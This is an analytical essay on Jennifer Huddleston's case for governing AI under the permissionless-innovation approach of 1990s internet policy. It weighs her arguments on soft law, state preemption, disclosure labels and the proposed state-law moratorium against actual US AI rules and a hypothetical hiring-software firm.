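# Jennifer Huddleston on permissionless innovation as the frame for AI policy

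## Permissionless innovation and the internet policy of the 1990s

Jennifer Huddleston is a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. She was previously a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia, and policy counsel at NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. Huddleston argues that the United States should govern artificial intelligence roughly as it governed the internet in the 1990s. Under that approach, people may build and sell new things without asking permission first, and legislators add rules only for harms that existing law does not cover.

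The usual name for this position is permissionless innovation, and one of its main advocates is Adam Thierer, Huddleston's former colleague and co-author at Mercatus. In a 2016 filing that Thierer posted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he and Andrea Castillo, also of Mercatus, defined it as the idea that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted ..." They allow an exception when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and say other problems can be dealt with later if they arise. They contrast this with the precautionary principle, the belief that governments should hold back innovations "until their developers can prove that they will not cause any harms" to people, organisations or even cultural norms and traditions.

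Permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on the objector, and precaution puts it on the inventor. But Thierer and Castillo define the two unevenly. They include an exception for serious harm in their own principle, while they define precaution as demanding proof of no harm at all, which nobody could provide even for a bicycle. Many supporters of precaution want something milder. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, for instance, states only that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. It makes more sense to treat the two principles as ends of a scale, with most actual rules in between.

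Lawyers describe the same choice by its timing. Under ex ante regulation, a company that makes electric kettles has to satisfy some rule before the first sale, such as obtaining a licence or sending a sample to a government laboratory. Under a system of ex post remedies, the company can sell the kettle without that step. If the handle comes off and boiling water scalds somebody, that person can sue, a regulator can order a recall, and a court can fine the company if it hid the defect. The laboratory test may catch the bad handle before anyone gets hurt, but the makers of safe kettles also have to pay for it and wait for it. Ex post remedies spare them that expense and delay, but a defect may come to light only when someone is scalded. These remedies can also prevent some injuries, since a maker who expects to pay for scalds has a reason to check the handles. Permissionless innovation relies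 heavily on that deterrent, so it needs courts and regulators that function.

### What Washington did

The central document of the 1990s policy is the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the Clinton White House issued in July 1997. Ira Magaziner, a senior adviser to the president, led the work. As Rinehart (2024), in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, recalls, eBay was then two years old and Amazon was only just up and running. The Framework has five principles:

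1. The private sector should lead, with industry regulating itself where possible.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce, including new taxes and bureaucratic procedures.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should support a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment for commerce".
4. Governments should recognise what is unusual about the internet, and should not assume that rules written for telephones and broadcasting fit it.
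5. Legal rules for online commerce should be consistent across state and national borders.

The third principle gives government the jobs of ensuring competition, protecting intellectual property and privacy, preventing fraud, fostering transparency, supporting transactions and helping to settle disputes. This list is fairly long, given that people now cite the document as a case for government leaving things alone.

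The administration thought electronic payment technology was changing too quickly for detailed rules and preferred, in the near term, to monitor experiments case by case. It expected that markets and self-regulation might fall short in the longer run, and that government might then have to act to keep payment systems sound and protect consumers. Ex post law can also produce a patchwork of rules, and the administration worried that inconsistent local tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) could increase litigation and leave consumers to pay for it. It therefore wanted clearer rules on jurisdiction and contracts that let the parties choose which law applied.

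The Framework was a statement of policy. Clinton gave it some force inside the executive branch with a directive, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), that federal agency heads "should be guided" by its principles in their work on electronic commerce. The Framework repealed no statute, gave companies no new legal rights, and could not bind Congress or the states. It called for state and local governments to work out a uniform approach to taxes among themselves and relied on the states to adopt the same model laws on contracts.

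Congress had enacted binding law in February 1996, more than a year before the Framework, with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The provision responded to a 1995 New York court ruling that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened them. Under that ruling, a company that moderated its message boards faced a greater risk of liability than one that ignored them. Under Section 230, no online service or user of one is treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. The section also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, and it overrides conflicting state laws.

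Under Section 230, people and online services remained liable for what they wrote themselves, and federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law still applied. The rest of the Communications Decency Act was restrictive. It made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, until the Supreme Court struck those provisions down in 1997 on free-speech grounds.

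The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 was narrower. It barred state and local governments for three years from taxing internet access and from placing multiple or discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce, such as a tax on online purchases that did not apply to the same purchases in a shop. Congress renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. States that already taxed internet access could at first continue to do so, and the act never exempted online purchases from ordinary sales tax. It also did not address consumer protection, privacy or product safety, which is one reason people disagree about whether it is a good precedent for AI.

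The omnibus statute that contained the Internet Tax Freedom Act also contained the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. It requires commercial websites that are aimed at children under 13, or that know they are dealing with such children, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from them. A week later Clinton signed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It shields hosting companies from damages for their users' copyright infringement if, among other conditions, they take material down after a proper notice. It also bans the sale of software and other tools designed mainly to break copy protection. In the Framework, the administration had promised legislation of this kind to carry out two copyright treaties concluded in December 1996.

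The bipartisan consensus of the 1990s accepted that law applied online. Clinton said in November 1998 that consumers should have the same protection in the "virtual mall" as in the shopping mall (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1998). Congress was also willing to write new, internet-specific duties when the internet was still young, as it did in the children's privacy law and the copyright law. But nobody needed a federal licence to open a website or an online shop, and no agency tested a search engine before its launch. This lack of prior approval is the feature of the period that best supports the permissionless reading.

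### From a history to a rule

The Mercatus writers turned this record into a general rule for new technology. In their 2016 filing, Thierer and Castillo wrote that the United States had made permissionless innovation the basis of internet policy from the early 1990s, and that it became the "secret sauce" of the digital revolution. They argued that policymakers who wanted to repeat that success should take a similar "light-touch" approach to AI. This follows only if the policy caused a good part of the success, which critics dispute, and if AI is like the internet in the ways that matter.

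The filing answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for views on the future of AI, six years before ChatGPT. It opposed academic proposals for an "Artificial Intelligence Development Act", a "Federal Robotics Commission" and a certification process in which developers would submit their systems for safety review. Thierer and Castillo made two main arguments against these proposals. The first was that regulators know too little about the future, so early rules will often address problems that never arise and will block the experiments through which people might have found better solutions. The second was that "AI" is too loose a category to regulate as one thing, because it already covered voice recognition, fraud detection and medical diagnosis, and a rule suited to one of these could easily hinder another. To show what was at stake, they cited an estimate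 that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the economy over ten years.

The second argument has held up better than some of the rest. In the filing, Thierer and Castillo treated the frightening scenarios as products of Hollywood, which was easier to defend in 2016 than it is now. They also conceded that regulators may have reason to look harder at kinds of AI that pose "substantial risks to public welfare", but they gave no test for when a risk is substantial or how much evidence of it a regulator needs before acting. A permissionless rule with an exception for serious harm depends on the answers to both questions.

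By 2024 other free-market think tanks were making the same case with ChatGPT in mind. R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) starts from a talk that Magaziner gave in Aspen in 1999, in which he praised governments for doing something they find very hard, "to agree not to act". The essay recommends that opponents of a new technology should have to show why it must not go forward, that the government should create no AI agency or licensing scheme, and that Congress should preempt conflicting state rules. The last recommendation goes further than the Framework, in which the Clinton administration mostly asked the states to coordinate, and is closer to what Congress did in Section 230 and the tax act.

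### Soft law

A product that is allowed by default may still not reach the market. In 2018 Audi was about to sell its A8 with Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver takes over on request. No rule explicitly forbade such cars on American roads, but Audi kept the feature out of the country because it could not tell how regulators would treat it. *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World*, a Mercatus Center essay by Thierer, Huddleston and the policy analyst Ryan Hagemann, describes the case. The essay accompanied their law review article on what fills such gaps in regulation.

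*Soft Law for Hard Problems* (Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer, 2018) argued that informal "soft law" was already the dominant way of governing new technology in the United States. Hard law means statutes and formal agency rules. Soft law creates expectations without being directly enforceable. It includes guidance documents, best practices, voluntary standards, and "sandboxes", in which a regulator relaxes some rules so that firms can try out a product. The private safety standards that many American shops expect a kettle to meet are also soft law. In the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, Hagemann adds that these instruments get their legitimacy from the multistakeholder process, in which officials, companies, academics and civil-society groups deliberate until they reach something like consensus. A federal agency usually convenes the meetings.

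The article attributes the lag in formal rulemaking mainly to the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law can. In an opinion piece for The Hill, Huddleston noted that the telephone took almost 50 years to reach half of American households, while the mobile phone took only five. The companion essay adds a second cause, a lawmaking process that works badly. Old rules pile up, special interests slow down new ones, and Congress lacks technical expertise. Companies also widen the gap by moving to friendlier jurisdictions, or by launching first and seeking approval afterwards, as some scooter firms did.

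Huddleston regards the lag as only partly a defect. In *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology* (2019), she observes that it sometimes lets a technology become indispensable to consumers before regulators catch up. But a product that people cannot do without is also hard to regulate if it turns out to be harmful.

The federal guidance on driverless cars was the three authors' favourite example. The Department of Transportation issued it in 2016 and revised it in 2017 and 2018. It was voluntary, with recalls, lawsuits and consumer protection law as a backstop. Huddleston's paper on deference uses the same guidance to show what can go wrong. The department published the first version without a formal public comment period beforehand, and it was unclear what would happen to a company that had relied on one version when the next one changed. She cites a federal appeals court that complained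 in 2000 about agencies making law this way, "without notice and comment, without public participation, and without publication". Courts might not help much, because a firm may struggle to show that a non-binding document has injured it, and judges often defer to agencies. The Supreme Court has since ended Chevron deference, the best-known form, but Huddleston had already expected soft-law disputes to depend on other doctrines.

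Thierer had made a harsher version of this complaint in *DOT's Driverless Cars Guidance* (Technology Liberation Front, 2016), written when the first guidance appeared. He took up the argument that "agency threats", such as warning letters and private meetings, betray the rule of law because no predictable procedure restrains the officials who make them. Huddleston warns in *Soft Law and Emerging Technology in the States* (2019) that soft law could turn into "soft despotism". She also raises a competition problem. If a city admits only a few scooter companies to a pilot programme, the flexibility becomes a privilege for those companies, so she proposes opening such schemes to every firm that meets basic conditions. Progressive critics worry instead that voluntary rules leave industry to police itself.

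Huddleston calls soft law a "second-best or least-worst option". She values it most where old, rigid rules would otherwise keep a useful product off the market, and is wary of it where a technology might have done well without special rules. She wants legislators to respond to a successful soft-law experiment by asking whether older, traditionally regulated firms in the same industry still need all of their rules, rather than by turning the experiment into binding requirements.

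## Huddleston's case for governing AI as the internet was governed

Huddleston has applied this outlook to AI in testimony, regulatory comments and essays, most of them written since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. She does not set out the whole argument in one place, but the same five claims recur:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with many unrelated uses, and people already use it every day.
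2. Nobody, including the government, can predict its best uses.
3. Rules written to prevent the worst uses of such a technology will also block harmless and valuable ones.
4. Most of the harms people fear come from bad actors who misuse AI, and existing law already reaches most of them.
5. In the 1990s the United States presumed that the internet should be free of regulation unless someone proved a need for it, and the country prospered as a result.

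Huddleston concludes that policymakers should extend the same presumption to AI.

The breadth of AI matters because a law has to define what it covers. In a statement for a Senate hearing on AI transparency in September 2023, Huddleston gave the most basic definition of AI as a computer or robot that can perform tasks associated with human intelligence. That includes autocorrect and translation software as well as ChatGPT. If Congress required a label on every product that uses AI, she argued, the label would appear on search engines and spellcheckers, and people would soon stop reading it. She made the same objection to labels on political advertising in *AI, Elections & Democracy* (Huddleston, 2023), a statement to a Senate forum that November. An advertisement might have to carry the warning merely because the campaign had put a filter on a photograph. A better-drafted law could avoid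 much of this, for instance by covering only realistic fake footage of a candidate. So the first three claims are strong against broad rules but much weaker against narrow ones.

In *White House Overreach on AI*, Huddleston (2024) told a House subcommittee that AI was helping to fight wildfires and enabling stroke victims to speak again. She also cited an estimate that it could raise productivity by 1.5 percent a year and global output by $7 trillion over a decade. She took this Goldman Sachs estimate from an article by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who present it as an optimistic forecast. Her argument rests on the point that officials cannot list in advance the uses they would be giving up, and it does not depend on the estimate. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) compared people who presume to know where AI is headed with people who presumed to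 know in 1996 where the internet was headed.

Harms are also hard to predict, so the argument depends heavily on the claim about existing law. In *Comments Regarding AI Accountability Policy*, a filing to a Commerce Department agency, Huddleston (2023) compared AI to a hammer, which people can use to build or damage things and which nobody bans. She cited Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who said that companies stay legally responsible when they let a "black-box model" make lending decisions. In the elections statement, Huddleston said legislators should determine where the harm occurs and whether existing law already addresses it before they write a new rule.

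The hammer comparison works well for fraud, since someone who clones a voice to steal money is committing theft with a new tool. It works less well when nobody intends harm, as when an employer buys software that turns out to reject older applicants. Existing law then has to cover careless users, and perhaps toolmakers, as well as malicious people. American discrimination law sometimes does, because an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that has unjustified unequal effects, even if the employer did not intend them.

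### The four principles

In November 2023, shortly after President Biden issued a long executive order on AI, Huddleston turned the argument into four policy principles in *What Might Good AI Policy Look Like?*, published by the Cato Institute. She restated the principles in June 2026 and wrote that she still believed in them.

Huddleston begins with a review of existing law, in which legislators should look for both significant harms that no law covers and old rules that keep useful AI off the market. She thinks the debate has been one-sided because it starts from the presumption that AI needs new regulation. She suggests regulatory sandboxes for health care and finance, where existing burdens can make compliance impossible.

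The second principle is to prevent a patchwork of state laws. At least 25 states considered AI legislation in 2023. By late 2025, according to a Cato Institute post, states had considered over 1,000 AI bills and passed more than 160 laws. A company that sells nationally has to comply with each applicable law, which is hardest for small firms. A state rule about how developers build a model can also affect people in other states, because a developer may withdraw the product nationwide rather than risk breaking one state's law.

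Huddleston cites data privacy, where the patchwork of state laws is older, as evidence of the cost. In *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, which she sent to the Justice Department and the National Economic Council in September 2025, she cited California's own estimate that complying with its privacy law would initially cost about $55 billion. She also cited a think tank's projection that the patchwork of state privacy laws would cost the economy over $1 trillion by 2032. These figures suggest that differing state laws can be expensive, but they do not measure the cost of AI laws, which may have quite different requirements.

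Huddleston wants Congress to displace only some state law on AI, and she takes her model from home-sharing services such as Airbnb. Some large cities effectively banned home-sharing, either outright or through heavy regulation, and some states then overrode them. The cities kept their traditional powers over matters such as rubbish and noise, so they could still fine a host whose guests held a party at three in the morning. Congress could likewise stop states from banning AI or regulating it broadly, while leaving them their traditional roles and the choice of whether to use it in their own offices. Huddleston also argues in the Cato Institute essay that states should not evade this limit by regulating indirectly, for instance by refusing to contract with any company that uses AI.

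The analogy is clearest for general laws and outright bans. A noise ordinance applies to every household, whether or not it takes paying guests, just as a fraud statute applies whether or not the swindler used AI. The analogy is less helpful for a rule that singles out AI but falls well short of a ban, such as a duty to test hiring software. It is also imperfect because cities get their powers from the state, which can generally take them back, while states have powers of their own and Congress needs a constitutional basis to override them. Huddleston finds that basis in Congress's power over interstate commerce, since she regards AI as interstate by nature.

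The third principle is that education should come before regulation. Huddleston's main concern here is deception through misinformation and deepfakes. She argues that people learned to judge photographs and video as those technologies spread, and that government should help them do the same with AI rather than dictate the norms. Her examples include AI4K12, which is developing national guidelines for teaching AI in schools, and a 2023 Florida law that requires lessons on social media in grades six to twelve. She would extend the approach to adults through public service campaigns. In the elections statement, she also pointed to Google's decision to require disclosure of AI in political advertisements as a sign that private norms were already forming.

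The Florida law is still a mandate, though it binds schools rather than software companies. Huddleston's examples show that such programmes exist, but not that they make people harder to fool. By 2026 Huddleston was also proposing education as a response to concerns about labour market disruption, where it would have to achieve more.

Huddleston's fourth principle covers the government's own use of AI. She wants agencies to use AI where it improves public services, and to remove barriers to doing so. She also wants clear limits on its use in areas such as law enforcement, and protection against government access to people's data. She is willing to set these rules in advance, which she generally resists for private companies. A libertarian could justify the difference by pointing out that people can't choose a different police force the way they can choose a different company's chatbot.

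### Rules that Huddleston accepts

Huddleston's presumption of freedom also leaves room for some new rules on private companies. In June 2023, Huddleston wrote that AI regulation should define the particular harms it redresses, or specific applications with "catastrophic, irreversible, irreparable risks that are likely to occur". In the transparency statement three months later, Huddleston wanted rules aimed at particular harms or uses of AI that were "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible".

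The later wording loosens the severity requirement to any harm that is either catastrophic or irreversible, but raises the required probability from "likely" to "certain or highly likely". A use of AI with a one-in-fifty chance of causing a catastrophe would therefore not meet the test. Huddleston gives no example of a use that would meet it and does not say who should estimate the odds. She seems to think few current fears qualify. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, Huddleston (2026) argued that people have found better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation.

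The test in Huddleston's September sentence makes more sense as the threshold for restricting a use of AI before it has hurt anyone than as a limit on all new regulation. Taken literally, the sentence might allow new regulation only for catastrophes, but she ends the same statement by accepting narrow interventions for "otherwise unaddressed harms", and most gaps in the law are much less serious than a catastrophe. Legislators could fix those gaps without meeting the test. If a lending statute turned out not to cover decisions made by software, for example, she would want legislators to clarify it.

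Huddleston again recommends soft law as an option between doing nothing and passing a statute, such as best practices on algorithmic bias and other matters where the direct harm is less clear. In the transparency statement, she adds that these practices "could be more formalized" if necessary, to deal with specific harms or to give companies legal certainty. This goes further than her earlier writing on soft law, in which she hoped that a successful experiment would lead legislators to deregulate older firms. Under her 2023 view, a voluntary testing standard for AI could become a legal requirement.

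When Congress does legislate, Huddleston wants it to give agencies narrow powers. She told PYMNTS, a financial technology news site, in 2023 that several agencies might otherwise rush to claim authority over AI. Her model is COPPA, the 1998 children's online privacy law. She says Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission specific powers to deal with a particular concern, without putting the agency in charge of data in general. For the same reason, she accepts that the Department of Transportation should apply its existing rules to driverless cars, but she doesn't think a chatbot's ability to give traffic information justifies the department regulating it.

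Huddleston's choice of COPPA shows that her model allows some ex ante duties, provided that they are narrow and that Congress has clearly authorised them. COPPA's parental-consent rule applies to a children's website from its first day, whether or not the site has ever harmed a child, although the site can open without government approval.

### A small firm's hiring tool

Suppose an eight-person firm in Ohio sells software that reads and ranks job applications. Its customers are shops and clinics around the country. The firm trained the software on past hiring decisions, and some people worry that it has learned to mark down older applicants.

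A legislator who followed Huddleston would start with existing law. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, and using software does not exempt them. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* describes guidance from New Jersey's civil rights agency that the state's existing discrimination law can apply to algorithms. The software company may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software rejected candidates because of characteristics such as race, age and disability. *Old Law, New Bias*, an article on the case, reports that a federal judge in California allowed the lawsuit to continue, with an age claim that millions of people over 40 could join. If the courts decided that software makers were not liable, the legislator could consider whether that left a gap and amend the statute.

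This part of the argument also depends on enforcement. In Tech Policy Press' *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission recalls that the agency had begun applying existing law to AI in hiring. The article also accuses the Trump administration of attacking a civil rights protection that helps ensure that hiring screens reflect what a job requires. A rejected applicant may have a good legal claim and still get no help from the agency. Often applicants will not know they had a claim, because nobody explains why the software gave them a low score.

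The second principle would affect the firm's finances more. According to a University of Richmond blog, New York City requires employers that screen applicants with AI to notify those applicants and commission an independent bias audit every year. Colorado's 2024 law, which the state has since delayed, requires reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, as well as documentation and notices. The Ohio firm's customers would probably expect it to help them comply with both laws. If Congress followed the home-sharing model, Colorado could not regulate AI broadly, but New Jersey could keep applying its general discrimination law. New York City's audit requirement is harder to classify because it singles out AI, as Colorado's law does, but governs hiring in one city and does not stop anyone from selling the software.

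Education would help a little. A clinic manager who understands how such software learns is more likely to want evidence of testing before buying it, and an applicant may at least realise that a machine did the ranking. But no course will let the applicant inspect the product. The fourth principle would apply only if a public body bought the software. A state could then require testing before its own agencies used it, as long as the conditions were not impossible to meet.

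If prior approval were required, the firm would have to submit its software to a regulator and wait for a licence before its first sale. It might have to apply again whenever it retrained the system. Suppose approval costs $100,000. A large company with 5,000 customers can recover this by charging each $20, while the Ohio firm, with 50 customers, has to charge each $2,000. Huddleston therefore argues that licensing favours incumbents, and adds that keeping new businesses out does not necessarily make consumers safer.

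The approval test might, however, detect the bias before the software had turned anyone away. Under Huddleston's approach, the bias may be discovered only after thousands of rejections, and the *Mobley* case took more than two years to become a national claim. The better approach for applicants depends heavily on whether the test works, since a poor test would burden the firm and still miss the bias. An annual audit is a compromise that lets the firm start selling at once and may still find the problem sooner than a lawsuit would.

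Prior approval for AI is plausible, though nobody in Washington has come close to licensing every small firm's hiring software. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes how even the Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models before issuing a much milder order in June 2026.

### What Huddleston shares with Thierer

Huddleston and Thierer, who had by then moved to the R Street Institute, both submitted statements to the March 2024 House hearing on Biden's executive order. They made many of the same points. Both praised the internet policy of the 1990s and objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law, to regulate AI developers. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*, Thierer (2024) also called for preempting state laws and relying on existing agencies, as Huddleston had in her essay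 a few months earlier. Most of her five claims belong to the tradition she shares with Thierer.

Thierer put more weight on national power. He told the subcommittee that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies were American, and that the United States would have faced a "Sputnik moment" if a Chinese company had launched the first major generative AI model. He also attached ten principles, several of them more specific than Huddleston's four. He wants regulators to judge AI systems by what they do rather than how they work, and he would ideally extend Section 230's liability protection to new AI systems. He also wants the government to spend more on fraud enforcement and welcome skilled immigrants. None of the ten principles covers public education about AI or limits on the government's own use of it, so those proposals are more distinctive to Huddleston.

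Huddleston gave about half of her statement to the separation of powers. Thierer made this complaint too, but Huddleston developed it into an argument addressed to people who liked Biden's policy. Congress was still debating what to do about AI, she argued, and a president who claims such authority rarely gives it back, so a later president with different views could use it. This objection does not depend on whether AI is like the internet or whether regulation slows innovation. Someone who wanted strict safety testing could accept it and conclude that Congress should require the testing. Huddleston applies the same principle to agencies, which she thinks should not regulate AI broadly unless Congress has explicitly told them to.

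Thierer and Huddleston have since come to differ less over national power. Thierer still emphasises it, and in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* he urged Congress to adopt a national framework so that the country could "win the computational revolution". But Huddleston (2026) also appealed to global competitiveness in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, arguing that the American AI industry would suffer if policy prevented competitive open-source models from developing in the United States.

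## How the argument judges actual AI rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system behave dangerously. The requirement started at 10^26 computing operations of training, a threshold that probably no model had reached at the time. The order also told many agencies to study AI in their own fields and prepare guidance.

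In her March 2024 testimony, Huddleston called President Biden's AI order a shift towards a precautionary and permissioned approach, based partly on its tone. President Trump's 2019 order had aimed to reduce barriers to using AI, whereas Biden's, she thought, nudged agencies to act even where it left them a choice. She objected most to its use of the Defense Production Act, which Congress had designed for national security crises. She said the order made developers of high-risk products notify the government and submit to government-run red-teaming.

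That description goes too far. Companies had to hand over test results, but they did not have to submit their models to government testers, and no official could block a release over bad results. The duty was ex ante, applying before release, but it required notice rather than permission. A defender of the order could add that the government has long used the Act to collect information from companies about the country's industrial base, and that Biden's order was much closer to this than to taking over a factory.

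None of this addresses Huddleston's objection that such rules should come from Congress. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and by the end of that year had issued one of his own.

### Disclosure labels

Huddleston's case against mandatory AI labels is easier to defend, at least for general labels. She points out that labelling every spellchecker would cause fatigue, and that companies would have to pay for compliance even though their products had not changed. She also thinks a general label gives people nothing to act on. A notice that a banking app "uses AI" does not tell a customer whether the software set the interest rate on a loan or corrected the spelling of a street name. The best way to explain what the AI does differs between products, and she does not want the government to design user interfaces.

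But legislators can write much narrower rules. In *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, Ko and Stroud (2026) describe an Arizona proposal that they helped discuss early on. It would have required disclosure only when someone presented synthetic or materially altered media in a way likely to mislead a reasonable viewer. A spellchecker would never trigger that rule, nor would most filtered photographs.

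California's AI Transparency Act, which Center Forward (2026) lists among the state's more targeted measures, instead requires large providers of generative AI to embed hidden markers in the images, video and audio that their systems produce. Software reads these markers, so consumers don't see another warning and the fatigue objection does not apply. People can sometimes strip the markers out, which limits what the law can achieve. Huddleston's objection to state rules on interstate products might still apply, because a provider is unlikely to build separate image generators for California and Nevada.

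### Why the state's border matters

Huddleston distinguishes between rules on how developers build AI and rules on what people do with it inside a state. In a Cato Institute essay from late 2025, she treats model development and computing power as interstate matters. She argues that state rules on either one affect people in other states and fix requirements for a technology that is still changing quickly. Even state rules meant to help companies can burden them. If every state set up its own regulatory sandbox and none recognised the others' approvals, a company might have to apply 50 times.

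She would let states keep their general laws and control how their own agencies use AI. They could also reform their energy policy, and amend old laws to permit AI or to clarify that using AI does not excuse an offence.

In *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2025) disputes the premise that AI is interstate by nature. Goodman imagines Tennessee regulating educational software that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. Huddleston's argument works well for a chatbot that millions of people use in every state, but it is hard to see why Congress should have to settle the Tennessee case.

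Anyone who wants courts to strike down state AI laws without help from Congress also faces a legal difficulty. Under the dormant commerce clause doctrine, the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress also limits the states, even when Congress hasn't acted. In a Cato Institute response to Trump's December 2025 order, Huddleston welcomed signs that this argument might revive. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. After that decision, challengers have to show more than that a state law changes how companies behave elsewhere. A statute from Congress would be a much firmer basis for the limits on state AI laws that Huddleston wants.

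### What the cost figures measure

The two privacy-law figures Huddleston cites, $55 billion and over $1 trillion, measure different things. The $55 billion comes from a 2019 economic assessment prepared for California's attorney general. It is the cost of one state's law, so companies would face a similar cost if Congress enacted the same rules nationwide.

The projection of over $1 trillion is more relevant, because it includes the costs that state laws impose on businesses in other states. Daniel Castro and colleagues at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published it in January 2022. It assumes ten years of separate privacy laws in all 50 states. Huddleston describes it as the cost of the "current patchwork" by 2032, although by her count only a little more than 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws when she wrote.

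AI laws may also cover far fewer companies than privacy laws, which apply to almost any business with a website and enough customers. A law on the most powerful AI models may apply to only a handful. The one piece of evidence about AI itself in Huddleston's comments is that Colorado delayed its AI law partly because of the cost. This suggests the law's supporters had underestimated the burden, but it doesn't show the total cost nationwide.

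### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI-specific rules for ten years. The ban would have covered rules on AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", which included software whose scores or recommendations materially influence a human decision. The main exceptions, as Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, were laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like comparable non-AI systems.

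New Jersey's general discrimination law would still have applied to the Ohio firm that sells hiring software, but Colorado's AI law would not have. New York City's bias audit requirement probably would not have applied either, since it singles out automated hiring tools.

Huddleston supported the moratorium in a June 2025 essay and again in her September comments. She argued that it would give Congress time to debate a federal policy before a costly patchwork developed, and that general laws would stay in force in the meantime. Her precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act. She credits that act and Section 230 with preventing a patchwork in the internet's early years.

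Goodman thinks the tax act is a poor precedent. It dealt with taxes, which are easy to identify, and its first ban lasted three years, while the AI moratorium covered a vast and vaguely defined area for ten years. Goodman suggests that "data analytics" producing a score could even include a city's method for deciding which buildings to inspect first. The bill also went further than the "learning period" Thierer originally proposed, which would have let states require some transparency, because the House text blocked state documentation requirements.

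The bill may also have gone further than Huddleston's principles. She would let states decide how their agencies use AI, but Goodman thinks the moratorium would have blocked a Texas proposal to make state agencies tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. If Goodman is right, people who share Huddleston's view of the states' role had a good reason to ask for amendments.

Critics also complain that Congress would have removed state rules without putting anything in their place. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) wants Congress to set minimum protections and let states add to them, as the Clean Air Act does. Huddleston instead wants a federal privacy law to be "a ceiling not a floor", because small firms gain little from a national standard if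 every state can add to it.

The 1990s record helps the moratorium's defenders here because, as Frazier and Thierer note, Congress did not create a federal internet tax when it restricted state ones. The moratorium therefore resembles its precedent in lacking a federal standard, although it differs in breadth and length. But while a state that cannot tax internet access loses revenue, a state that cannot make companies test hiring software leaves rejected applicants to rely on general discrimination law. The case for the moratorium therefore depends on how well that law works.

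Congress passed Section 230 after courts disagreed about the liability of online services, so Alvarez expects it to act on AI if state laws ever conflict as seriously. Huddleston would rather not wait, since some companies may have withdrawn their products by then.

The constitutional dispute is less one-sided than Goodman suggests. She cites *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate. But the Court also approved the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from regulating airline prices, because it gives airlines a federal right to be free of such rules. Supporters of the moratorium could have defended it on the same ground, though nobody knows whether a court would have agreed.

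The Senate's version of the moratorium on state AI laws dropped the House's exemption for criminal law. Alvarez says this could have threatened a Utah statute on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Senator Ted Cruz then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills, and a compromise shortened it to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned the compromise she had co-sponsored, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Alvarez, who opposed the measure, blames its drafting and the budget procedure for much of the defeat, and warns against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to limits on state AI law.

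### When allies use executive power

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 with the annual defence bill. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the House majority leader no longer thought the bill was the best place for it, and that a separate measure seemed unlikely to get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed federal agencies to identify and challenge burdensome state AI laws, and it linked some federal funding, including broadband money, to states' AI policies. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how federal law might displace state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs" of AI models.

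Huddleston had already assessed a draft of the order in the late-2025 Cato Institute essay. She saw little problem with telling the Justice Department to consider lawsuits, since it could bring them anyway. She was more worried about the broadband condition, which resembled the failed legislation, and wrote that making "legislation" by executive order "raises concerns regardless of the administration." She also doubted that the FTC should decide which state laws affect the truthfulness of AI, because a federal ruling on what is true would threaten free speech, as the state laws themselves might.

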